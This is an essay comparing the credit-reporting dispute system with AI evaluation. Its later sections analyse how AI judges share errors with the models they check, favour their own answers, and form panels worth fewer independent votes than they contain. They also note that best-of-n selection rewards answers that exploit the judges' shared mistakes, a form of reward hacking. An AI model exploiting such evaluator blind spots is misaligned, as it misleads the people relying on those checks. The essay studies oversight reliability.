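An investigation can be unreasonable if the furnisher ignores better information it already has. The Third Circuit's *Michael Ritz v. Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025) concerned two men who took a leased car back to a Nissan dealership on the due date. The dealership refused to accept it because they had no appointment, but they left it there anyway. Nissan's finance company kept charging them. Its complaints department later concluded that they owed nothing and asked the credit department to remove the delinquency. The credit department refused because a letter from the dealership had a typo in the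 vehicle identification number, although an employee admitted that the letter was very clearly about their car. Nissan kept confirming the debt to the bureaus. The judges sent the case back for trial without needing to settle the question of legal disputes. A jury could find the investigation unreasonable because Nissan's two departments had failed to communicate.

### What testimony reveals

Lawsuits have produced much of what the public knows about how people handle disputes. The CFPB's examiners can inspect a bureau's procedures, but the agency generally keeps their findings confidential and doesn't name companies in its public summaries. In a lawsuit, lawyers can question employees under oath, and the answers often end up in a published opinion. The clerks' quota in Cushman's case and the MBNA agents' admission that they never consulted applications both became public this way.

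Testimony about how agents routinely handle disputes is more useful than the verdict for judging the whole system. People with strong evidence and large losses are more likely to find a lawyer, so their disputes are not a fair sample, and one win doesn't show how often a bureau is wrong. But an agent who testifies that she never opens an application is also describing thousands of other disputes.

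Even after the recent growth in lawsuits, very few disputes reach a court. To recover damages from a furnisher under the approach in *Suluki*, a consumer has to show all of the following:

- She disputed the entry through a bureau, and the bureau notified the furnisher.
- The entry was inaccurate or incomplete.
- The furnisher's investigation was unreasonable.
- A reasonable investigation would have reached a different result.
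- The furnisher was at least negligent.

People who complain only to the lender, which is the most natural route, do not meet the first requirement. Cushman got her answer that way, but a direct complaint does not give a consumer the right to sue the furnisher over its investigation. If the furnisher acted willfully, a consumer who can sue may claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a financial loss, as well as punitive damages. Otherwise, she can recover only her actual losses and attorneys' fees. Suluki disputed her account in 2019 and lost her appeal in 2025.

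Some awards are large. Julie Miller, an Oregon woman, spent about two years trying to get Equifax to remove another person's information from her file. In 2013, the jury in *Miller v. Equifax* awarded her about $18.6 million, of which $180,000 was compensation and the rest was punitive damages. The judge later reduced the punitive damages to $1.62 million, nine times the compensation. The reduced total of $1.8 million comes to about 20 cents per dispute if spread over a year at Equifax's more recent volume of 765,000 disputes a month. An occasional verdict of that size would not justify the $25 signature check in the example above, though a bureau also has to consider legal fees and its reputation.

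One advantage of private suits is that a change of government cannot end them. Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi (2026), in *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update*, report that the CFPB, which was also dropping enforcement cases, withdrew nearly all its FCRA guidance in May 2025. The withdrawal could also make private suits harder to win. Courts look to authoritative guidance when they decide whether a violation was willful, and with less guidance, a company may find it easier to defend its reading of the law.

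A class action can cover many disputes at once if the company handled them all under the same policy. TransUnion refused to reinvestigate disputed credit inquiries because, it said, its files accurately recorded that a lender had made them. The CFPB alleges that Experian does much the same. In August 2020, a federal judge allowed consumers to challenge TransUnion's policy as a group. More than two years later, the company was still asking him to break up the class, and both sides had submitted extensive depositions and expert reports (*Norman v. TransUnion, LLC*, 2023). A class action over false verifications would be harder still, because each member would have to show that her own entry was wrong.

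## Why has the dispute process been so hard to fix?

In 2009, Wu described credit bureaus that reduced disputes to codes and accepted whatever furnishers answered. In 2025, after a settlement with state attorneys general and years of federal examinations, the CFPB found much the same at Equifax. Possible reasons include the bureaus' incentives, the large number of disputes, and how little it costs a bureau to uphold a false entry. All of these could contribute, but they call for different remedies. More staff or better software should help if the main problem is volume, but if it is incentives, a bureau might use the same software to reject disputes faster.

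### The industry's defense

Stuart Pratt, then president of the trade association CDIA, defended the system at a December 2012 Senate Banking Committee hearing, published as *Making Sense of Consumer Credit Reports* (2013). The law gives bureaus 30 days to resolve a dispute, and Pratt testified that automation let them do it in 14. That speed matters to someone applying for a mortgage, and disputing an entry is free. He added that 95 percent of the people who disputed an entry in the industry-funded PERC study were satisfied with the result.

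Pratt also defended the codes, arguing that a lender investigates "That is not my account" the same way whether it receives a letter or a code. About 85 percent of mailed disputes were standard forms or single-page letters, another 10 percent were identity theft reports, and only 2 or 3 percent contained anything more. Forwarding letters also raised a legal problem, because a consumer may discuss several accounts on one page and a bureau cannot send one bank information about another bank's account.

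His main point was that furnishers, which hold the original records, report voluntarily and could stop sharing their data if they found disputes too burdensome. People with complicated disputes were increasingly going straight to the lender.

The speed is a benefit, and no bureau could replace the lender's own records. The 95 percent satisfaction rate is weaker evidence, since a satisfied consumer may still have a wrong entry, and PERC's participants had probably pursued their strongest cases. Only a small share of disputes included documents, but if Pratt's percentages applied to the roughly 8 million contacts the bureaus received in 2011, more than 400,000 came with an identity theft report or other substantial documents.

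### Who pays the bureaus

Corey Stone, a CFPB official, confirmed at the same hearing that the bureaus earned most of their revenue from financial institutions. A lender may pay a bureau for reports and also supply it with data, so when a bureau ought to question a company's answer to a dispute, that company is often its customer.

Consumers have no such leverage. Chi Chi Wu told the Senate Banking Committee that someone unhappy with a phone company can switch to another, but someone who wants a mortgage cannot avoid Experian. She gave the example of Asset Acceptance, which bought and collected old debts. The FTC had alleged that the company expected between 14 and 20 employees to handle half a million disputes a year, which Wu put at one every three minutes for each employee. One of the bureaus had sued Asset Acceptance for supplying inaccurate data, but Wu believed the company was still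 reporting debts because it was a paying customer.

Pratt objected that the bureaus did want good relationships with consumers. He said one of the three earned more from selling services directly to consumers than from its credit bureau. Stone put the three companies' consumer revenue at roughly a billion dollars, mostly from subscriptions that let people monitor their reports. But this income gives a bureau little reason to investigate disputes well. A subscriber who finds a false debt still cannot take her file elsewhere, and she may have subscribed because she was worried about errors.

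Lenders want accurate reports, which should push bureaus to check carefully, but a lender typically loses more by accepting a bad borrower than by rejecting a good one. If it earns $500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $5,000 on one that she doesn't, turning away nine good borrowers costs less than accepting one bad one. Wu, Best and Mancini argue in *Automated Injustice Redux* (2019), a follow-up to Wu's 2009 report, that this imbalance also explains why bureaus match data to people so loosely. Lenders would rather see a debt that belongs to somebody else than miss one that belongs to the applicant.

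Pratt and Wu both thought the bureaus were careful not to burden furnishers. Pratt thought a voluntary system made this necessary, while Wu thought furnishers had no right to be spared the work of investigating disputes, since they have a legal duty to do it.

### Mistakes that nobody reports back

A bureau's mistake is easier to detect when it deletes an accurate debt than when it upholds a false one. After a wrongful deletion, the furnisher can see that its entry is gone, and a lender that relied on the cleaner report may lose money. But a lender that turns an applicant away over a false debt never learns that she would have repaid. The applicant knows the debt is false, but the bureau has already rejected her dispute, and if she gives up, its records show a closed case.

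The measures that Pratt offered the Senate Banking Committee would not reveal these mistakes either. They included how many days disputes took to resolve, a score of 4.5 out of 5 in one company's customer survey, and the share of entries that people dispute, which was 0.17 percent for bank and store cards and about 1 percent for debts in collection. But people can't dispute entries they haven't seen, and only about one in five consumers looked at their report in a given year.

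Bureaus could get better feedback without reviewing every furnisher. Stone testified that the 100 largest furnishers supplied more than three-quarters of all tradelines. A bureau could ask each of them for the documents behind 200 randomly chosen verifications a year. Those 20,000 cases would be a tiny fraction of the disputes it handles, and they would show which furnishers confirm debts they cannot support. Smaller debt collectors would need a separate sample. The cost of checking every dispute therefore does not explain why bureaus know so little about their mistakes.

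### Credit repair and mass disputes

Pratt called credit repair one of the industry's greatest challenges and attributed 43 percent of the bureaus' mail to fraudulent credit repair. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2022) cites market research that counted as many as 46,000 credit repair businesses, most of them run by one person. The agency has sued several of these businesses for charging illegal fees or misleading customers.

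At the time, 44 percent of disputes arrived by mail, so Pratt's figure implies that disputes mailed by credit repair companies made up about 19 percent of the total. That is a heavy burden, but unless the companies also filed many disputes online, most disputes came from other sources.

The estimate also depends on how the bureaus recognize a credit repair letter. They later told a congressional committee about some of their methods, which the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023) describes. Experian looked for similar ink, fonts and wording, and TransUnion looked for several envelopes of the same size and color. These clues can reveal a mass mailing but not whether the debts are accurate. Some of a credit repair company's customers may have real errors in their files.

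If volume were the whole explanation, bureaus with more staff should have treated people better. The same committee collected figures for the staff who handled disputes and complaints:

| Bureau | 2019 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | 1,300 | 1,040 | −20% |
| Experian | 550 | 730 | +33% |
| TransUnion | 255 | 171 | −33% |

Equifax attributed its staff cuts to automation. Experian hired more staff, and also increased the number of employees answering complaints forwarded by the CFPB from 10 to 44. Yet by 2021 all three bureaus were correcting far fewer reports in response to those complaints. Experian's extra employees did not prevent the fall, but they may have been too few for the growing workload, and Experian had also changed its policy for deciding which complaints to answer.

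### What the 2015 settlement and federal examiners changed

In March 2015, the three bureaus settled with New York's attorney general, and in May they reached a similar agreement with 31 states. Wu and colleagues summarize the terms that concern disputes:

- When a bureau is not otherwise going to make the change a consumer wants, an employee must review her documents and have the discretion to make it.
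- Specialists must handle disputes about fraud, identity theft and files that mix up two people.
- The bureaus must compile dispute statistics for furnishers, give the states the names of those that are consistently inaccurate, and act against those that do not investigate properly.

The bureaus had until September 2018 to phase in the changes, which have no end date. As written, the settlement addressed both the ignored documents and the lack of feedback about furnishers.

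CFPB examiners, whose authority over the bureaus began in 2012, were pressing for similar reforms. In March 2017, the agency reported that at least one bureau had relied entirely on furnishers even though it had consumers' documents. The agency directed changes, and the bureaus began tracking furnishers with high dispute rates and refusing data from some that did not improve. They also agreed to review disputes independently.

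Wu and colleagues called this the most progress in decades, but concluded in 2019 that the central faults remained. Bureaus still mixed up people's files, furnishers still made superficial checks, and bureaus still accepted the results. One of their examples was Gary Sullivan, whom Chrysler Financial sued over a debt. Sullivan won, but the company kept reporting the debt through 21 disputes. An employee who handled one of them testified that she was trained not to read the account notes. The dispute form indicated that an image was attached, but she did not know whether it could be opened.

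This is good evidence that delivering a document does not ensure that anyone reads it. It is weak evidence about the settlement, because she testified in May 2015, before most of the reforms were due. Wu and colleagues also cited the rise in credit reporting complaints from 53,900 in 2016 to about 100,000 in 2017. They acknowledged that many people had probably checked their reports for the first time after hackers stole the data of 148 million people from Equifax that year. Complaints could have increased even if the reports had not become less accurate.

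Equifax agreed in 2015 to have employees review consumers' documents and to let those employees overrule furnishers. According to the CFPB's 2025 consent order, the company was still largely failing to do either.

Some reforms made lasting changes to what reports contain. When the bureaus adopted stricter standards for matching public records to people, they removed more than 90 percent of lawsuit records and half of tax liens. The settlement barred them from listing medical debts less than 180 days old, which gives insurers time to pay. In 2022, the bureaus announced further limits that the CFPB expected to remove most individual medical debts in collection from reports.

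A bureau can apply rules like these to millions of entries without deciding who is right about any of them, whereas reviewing a consumer's receipt takes time and judgment in every case. An outsider can also easily check whether the bureau has complied. The rules probably removed many accurate records too, which is a drawback for lenders, but they spared many people from needing the dispute process.

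### Complaining to the CFPB

A consumer who loses a dispute can complain to the CFPB. Congress created this second line of appeal in 2003, and the FTC ran it at first. If the consumer has already disputed the entry with the credit bureau, the bureau must review whether it met its legal duties and report the outcome to the agency. Between 2004 and 2007, the bureaus reviewed complaints about more than 17,000 items and resolved 10,600 of them, roughly 62 percent, as the consumer had asked. The people who complained were presumably persistent and had better cases than most, but the bureaus had apparently already had a chance to fix these entries.

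The CFPB began accepting credit reporting complaints through its own portal in October 2012. It forwards each complaint to the company, which has up to 60 days to give a final answer. The CFPB doesn't decide who is right, but it sees the answer, so the credit bureau handles the complaint with its regulator watching.

The company also reports whether it gave "relief", which for a bureau usually means changing the credit report. Relief doesn't prove that the report was wrong, and the bureaus classify their own answers. Equifax reported almost no relief in 2022, but in one sample, about half of its letters described changes to the consumer's report.

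According to the CFPB's 2022 report, the bureaus gave relief in nearly 25 percent of eligible complaints in 2019 and in less than 2 percent in 2021. The change began around April 2020, when the bureaus started sending form letters in bulk. They replied to about half of complaints by saying that they suspected a third party was involved and would do nothing further. They replied to another 30 percent by saying that they had passed the complaint to their ordinary dispute department, where the CFPB could not see the result. Equifax and Experian had been taking more than three weeks on average to close a complaint. By mid-2020, all three bureaus took less than ten days.

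People who had complained before accounted for about 35 percent of credit reporting complaints in 2019 and more than half by the third quarter of 2021, so the filters may have created some of the volume that the bureaus used to justify them.

The bureaus also differed widely on how many people had already disputed the entry with them. For 2020, Equifax reported an earlier dispute in 70 percent of eligible complaints and TransUnion in 7 percent, even though most of these consumers had complained about more than one bureau. The CFPB concluded that the figures were no longer reliable, and a bureau that cannot find an earlier dispute can hardly review whether it handled that dispute properly.

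### How a filter removes valid complaints

According to one form letter, the bureaus suspected that a complaint came from a credit repair company if, for example, its wording resembled that of at least 20 others within 45 days, or if several consumers had used the same email address. But consumers also copy the sample letters that the CFPB and the FTC publish to help people explain an error clearly, and the CFPB found that complaints using them had triggered the filters.

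Similar wording is a clue to who wrote a complaint but not to whether it is true, so a filter that relies on it can stop valid complaints even if the clue is fairly good. In an invented example, credit repair companies send 600 complaints about accurate entries, and consumers send 400 about false ones. The filter stops 90 percent of the companies' complaints, but it also stops half of the consumers' complaints because many consumers copied a sample letter.

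| | Sent | Stopped | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry is accurate | 600 | 540 | 60 |
| Entry is false | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **740** | **260** |

Only 40 percent of the original complaints were valid, compared with 77 percent of those that got through the filter. The filter seems to work very well to an employee who answers the complaints that got through, because she never sees the 200 valid ones it stopped.

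The bureaus' real filters do not seem to have worked even this well. The bureaus loosened them between late December 2021 and April 2022, and the CFPB compared complaints that received individual answers before and after the change, counting only answers from staff accounts active in both periods. The rate of relief rose from 14 percent to more than 56 percent. If the filters had mostly removed bad complaints, the rate should have been higher while they were strict.

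Part of this jump came from a change in the mix of companies, because TransUnion, which now gave relief most often, gave 77,000 individual answers, up from 8,800. But each bureau's own rate rose too. TransUnion's went from just under 19 percent to just under 80, and Experian's rose by 22 percentage points. The share of Equifax's letters that described a change rose from about 52 to 79 percent.

The CFPB took this as evidence that the filters had stopped complaints that deserved relief. Another possible explanation is that Experian and TransUnion, which loosened their filters within weeks of the CFPB's critical report, also told their employees at that time to grant relief more readily. Comparing the same employees rules out turnover as an explanation, but not new instructions.

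Other evidence avoids part of this problem. Nearly 24,000 people whose complaints the bureaus had once screened out later complained again and got relief. Some of them had a new complaint, and relief may have become easier to get, so the figure can't be used as a count of valid complaints that the filters stopped. Still, it makes it hard to believe that the people the bureaus turned away rarely had a case.

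The CFPB has to filter complaints too. In the year to September 2022, it received nearly a million complaints about credit reporting but sent only about 565,000 to companies, largely because it was trying to stop third parties who hid their involvement. But when it rejects a complaint, it writes to the person named and explains how to submit a new one. Companies in other industries that suspect a complaint is unauthorized typically ask the consumer whether she approved it. The bureaus could have done the same. A short message would separate most people who wanted an answer from those whose names somebody had used without permission, though it would not show whether the debt was accurate.

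### Letters written by AI

The 2023 report includes a dispute letter that the CFPB generated with ChatGPT a few weeks after the chatbot's release. The agency warned that letters written with such tools would share phrases, which might trigger the bureaus' filters even though the consumers had written to the bureaus themselves.

AI can also defeat filters that look for similar text. A credit repair company can ask it for a thousand letters that make the same false claim in different words. The filters would then miss the company's letters and stop some from honest consumers.

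AI also makes dispute letters easier to write. The effort of writing one probably kept many weak disputes out of PERC's study, but it also led some people to give up on disputing debts they didn't owe. Now almost anyone can produce a fluent letter in a minute. Bureaus will have to judge disputes more by their evidence, which the CFPB has repeatedly found that they neglect.

The three bureaus can also reach very different results from the same evidence. In July 2022, more than 8,000 complaints went to all three on the same day with identical text and attachments. About 51 percent of Equifax's answers described a change to the report, compared with 42 percent of TransUnion's and 28 percent of Experian's. The quality of the complaints cannot explain the gap, though the reports may have differed to begin with.

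### Relief falls again

The improvement of 2022 did not last at Experian:

| Year | Complaints that ended in relief |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Nearly 25% at the three bureaus together |
| 2021 | Less than 2% at the three bureaus together |
| 2022 | Most at TransUnion, nearly half at Experian |
| 2024 | Nearly 20% at Experian |
| 2025 | Less than 1% at Experian |

The figures for 2019 and 2021 cover only people who said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau, so small differences between rows mean little. The last two figures come from ProPublica, which also found that TransUnion's rate was fairly steady for years, then began to fall sharply in the summer of 2025. Both declines followed the CFPB's cutbacks under its new leadership. *Lawmakers Demand Answers About Growing Number of Unfixed Mistakes on Credit Reports* (Jacobs, 2026) reported that four Democratic senators wrote to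 the bureaus about the findings in the spring of 2026.

Complaint volume is again the competing explanation. Complaints to the CFPB rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025. Sichelman, a columnist for *Banker & Tradesman*, quotes a CFPB spokesperson who described the system as "inundated with submissions from bots and third-party credit repair firms". Worthless complaints would lower the rate of relief, but probably not this far. If Experian had given relief in 20 of every 100 complaints, and its volume had then doubled with complaints that deserved none, its rate would have dropped to 10 percent, not below 1 percent.

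Such a flood also wouldn't explain why Equifax's rate held up, unless it mostly missed the company. That seems unlikely, because more than 85 percent of eligible complaints between 2018 and 2020 came from people who had complained about more than one bureau. SAN's *Gutted Consumer Financial Protection Bureau leaves some without credit help* notes that Equifax's new consent order had brought ongoing oversight. One company over one year is weak evidence, but together with the rise in relief around the CFPB's 2022 report, it suggests that the bureaus' answers depend partly on whether a regulator is watching.

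This will be harder for outsiders to study. The CFPB changed the portal in June 2026 and has stopped publishing complaint narratives, in which consumers describe what went wrong. Wu and colleagues used these narratives in their 2019 report. Researchers could also search them for mass-produced complaints to test the bureaus' claim that most of the increase is illegitimate.

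## Do AI judges repeat the errors of the models they check?

A furnisher that checks a dispute against the database the disputed entry came from cannot find an error in that database. An AI judge has an advantage because it can work out the answer from scratch. If a model calculates that a beam needs 40 kilograms of steel, the judge can redo the calculation and may get 55.

But the judge may also redo the calculation in the same wrong way. Developers train models on much of the same text with similar methods, so two models from different companies can pick up the same misconception. The judge then approves the wrong answer after a real attempt to check it.

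### Judging without an answer key

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge with no answer key as a hidden problem-solver that forms its own answer and approves the model's answer if the two match. The judge's usefulness then depends on *c*, the chance that its own answer is right, and *s*, the chance that it reaches the same wrong answer as the model when the model is wrong. It approves a right answer with probability *c* and a wrong one with probability *s*.

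If the share of problems a judge solves (*c*) equals the share of the model's mistakes it repeats (*s*), its approval gives no information about whether an answer is right. For example, a judge that solves 60 percent of the problems and repeats 60 percent of the model's mistakes approves 60 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones. In general, the chance that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, counting ties as half, is ½(1 + *c* − *s*), which is one half, the same as a coin toss, when *c* and *s* are equal.

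In the experiments, AI judges did no better than chance on research mathematics, where they could barely solve the problems themselves. Their scores were usable on factual questions and graduate-level science.

The model applies to questions with a single right answer and no outside evidence. Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. A judge might detect that a formula gives a length in kilograms even if it couldn't derive the formula, or detect a false step in a proof it couldn't have found.

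### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose a model and its judge are each wrong on 10 percent of items, and every item is either right or wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10 percent of 10 percent of items, or 1 percent, and these errors pass the check.

The error correlation, written ρ, measures how far their errors coincide. It is 0 if they coincide only as often as chance would produce and 1 if the model and the judge fail on exactly the same items. When both have the error rate *p*, the share of all items that are wrong and still pass is:

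*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The overlap cannot be larger than *p*, so it can exceed chance by at most *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*). The correlation determines how much of that maximum excess occurs.

| Error correlation | Wrong items that pass | False verification rate | Right items rejected | Items approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 9% | 82% |
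| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 4.5% | 91% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

All columns except the false verification rate are shares of all items. The judge is 90 percent accurate in every row, so testing accuracy alone would not distinguish a useful judge from a useless one. The number of false alarms is misleading because it falls as the check gets worse. A developer who chose the judge that engineers complained about least could end up with the one most like the model.

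With better models, fewer errors pass, but the judge still misses about half of the errors that remain. If both error rates fall to 5 percent and the correlation stays at 0.5, undetected errors fall from 5.5 to 2.6 percent of items, while the false verification rate falls only from 55 to 52.5 percent.

The formula overstates how many of the model's errors the judge approves when a question has several possible wrong answers, because the judge can choose a different wrong answer and so reject the model's. In the middle row, the judge is wrong on 55 of every 100 items the model gets wrong. If it chose the same wrong answer as the model in 60 percent of those cases, it would approve 33 of the 100.

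### How alike are models' mistakes?

The 60 percent in that example is a measured figure. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They took every pair of models, picked out the questions that both got wrong, and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option:

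| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. Pairs of more accurate models did too, even when their companies and architectures differed. Some of the agreement probably comes from the questions, since a well-written test includes wrong options that look right. The agreement is still a problem, because a judge would choose the same wrong options.

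Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The grades were too high for models weaker than the judge, because the judge counted shared mistakes as correct, and too low for stronger models. A judge that is right 80 percent of the time can give a perfect model only 80 percent, because it marks the model down wherever the judge itself is wrong. This is a simplified kind of judging, since a judge that reads an explanation might be persuaded to abandon its own answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

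Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that did read the answers. They first needed a fair measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by both being right. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), is:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

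The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. If each model is 90 percent accurate on ten-option questions, the expected agreement is about 81 percent. If they actually agree 90 percent of the time, their CAPA score is about (0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or 0.47. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, so a confident match counts for more than a less confident one.

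The researchers put 8,707 questions to 39 models in two forms, multiple-choice and free-text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the solutions. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate judges resemble accurate models, which deserve higher marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

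One judge from the Qwen family, for example, marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. The judge therefore ranked the two in the wrong order and approved far more answers from both than their scores justified.

In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions explained little of this similarity. The study shows only a correlation, and nobody has an easy way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse. The models it tested are also well behind today's.

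### Judges that prefer their own answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where the judge is most similar to the model it checks, which is a model judging its own answers. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote each one. To separate favoritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

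All eight models favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Even models whose answers the others ranked among the worst did so. Showing the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding names is not a solution. Predictability may explain the bias. In earlier work that Ansari and colleagues cite, AI judges gave higher ratings than people did to text the judges could easily predict, and a model can presumably predict its own writing very easily.

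But the other seven models can also be wrong, so a model that prefers its own answer could sometimes be right. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compares AI judges with clinical specialists. The judges generally agreed with the specialists on which AI tool was best but differed on the rest of the ranking. GPT-5.5 favored itself so strongly that its rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the specialists' (−0.2).

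AI judges do not always favor their own model family. *UXBench* (2026), a test of how well AI assistants serve their users, found that GPT and Gemini judges strongly preferred answers from their own families, while Claude Opus 4.7 rated Claude answers too low. In *GAUGE* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out tasks for simulated users, a Claude judge inflated the scores of Claude agents by about 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, relative to a GPT judge, but the two ranked the agents in nearly the same order. The similar rankings would reassure a developer choosing between agents, but if any answer above a fixed score goes straight to the public, an extra 0.75 points could let a bad one through.

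### Why more judges may not help

Averaging the scores of several judges can cancel out their individual errors, but not an error they all share. Suppose a response deserves 5 out of 10. Three judges each add 2 points because it sounds confident, and they also make individual errors of +1, −2 and +1. Their scores are 8, 5 and 8, so the average is 7, which is still 2 points too high.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the general formula. If each of *J* judges makes errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is:

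σ² × (1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*)

As the panel grows, the first part shrinks toward zero and the second approaches ρ. A panel of correlated judges is therefore worth fewer independent judges than it contains. The equivalent number is *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ):

| Judges on the panel | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

Disagreement among the judges doesn't reveal the shared error either. With only the shared error and no individual errors, all three judges would have given the response a 7 and looked perfectly reliable. They would have given the same scores if the response deserved a 7. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can distinguish these two cases without further assumptions. Distinguishing them requires an outside reference, such as a verified answer.

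Shared errors matter even more when a model generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, because this favors answers that benefit from the judges' errors. In the example above, it would favor confident answers. The more answers the model generates, the more likely it is that the judges will badly overrate one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on pairs of sentences. Each model decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open, and Kohli compared the verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. They voted unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously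 wrong.

Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not share. But even on the items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. Kohli estimates that panels of people would be worth four to six independent judges, so people also share mistakes, but fewer.

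The best single judge matched or beat Kohli's panel on every dataset. The same happened in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly and the best model alone answered 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but voting could not identify which one. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

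Choosing the best judge requires answers that somebody has already verified, and a panel sometimes outperforms that judge anyway. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of models and instructions was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed every individual judge. This equivalent number of votes measures how much separate evidence a panel provides, not its accuracy.

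A developer can also change how a panel decides. For grading mathematical proofs, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that requiring unanimous approval let through fewer bad proofs than a majority vote did, but rejected more good ones. Unanimity is safer when false verifications are the main worry, but it can't stop an error that every judge shares.

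### Stronger judges and different judges

Newer models make fewer mistakes as judges, but their remaining mistakes overlap a great deal. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with trusted labels. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their average error correlation was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

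Each judge was around 92 percent accurate and made only about 32 errors, so the correlation is uncertain. The researchers put it between 0.42 and 0.68. It is also a correlation between the errors of different judges, not between a judge's errors and those of the model it checks. If the same correlation applied between a judge and the model, and both were wrong 8 percent of the time, the formula for right-or-wrong items would give a false verification rate of about 60 percent. That figure is not a measurement, but it shows that a judge with 92 percent accuracy could miss most of a model's errors.

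Using judges from different companies did not help much in this test. The strongest models' errors were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found a larger benefit from mixing models. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 across repeated answers from one model, compared with 0.47 across models from different families. But the gain in accuracy from mixing nearly vanished when the models were all equally strong.

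Mixing strong and weak judges adds more independence. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one, which anyone can download, was 0.07. On the 400 pairs, a mixed panel of 11 judges was still slightly less accurate than the three top models (91.5 against 93.3 percent), because the weak judges made many mistakes of their own. On a harder set of 300 pairs about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3 against 68 percent).

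Another possibility is to build a judge that works differently. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers and write no text. Ordinary language-model judges reason before they answer. Both kinds of judge scored essays, chatbot replies and similar material against written criteria, and the researchers compared the results with human scores.

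The researchers took each decision model's most confident wrong verdicts and checked whether three ordinary judges had made the same mistakes. For Jev, 96 percent of the judges' verdicts repeated the error, compared with about 50 percent expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 48 percent. This undermines the popular practice of saving money by letting a cheap judge decide the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to an expensive one. The arrangement did cut costs, but it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

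Some of these shared errors may come from problems with the human scores. Among items that several people scored, most of Jev's confident errors were on those where the scorers disagreed. The human scorers may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If so, the judges agreed with one another because they all applied the criteria as written.

### The same evidence, the same mistake

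Judges can also fail together because they see the same bad evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used three models to settle bets about real events by searching for what had happened. The models' errors were correlated at 0.53 to 0.69, typically because the documents they found were ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. This is the closest match to the credit system, where one furnisher's false record can mislead all three bureaus.

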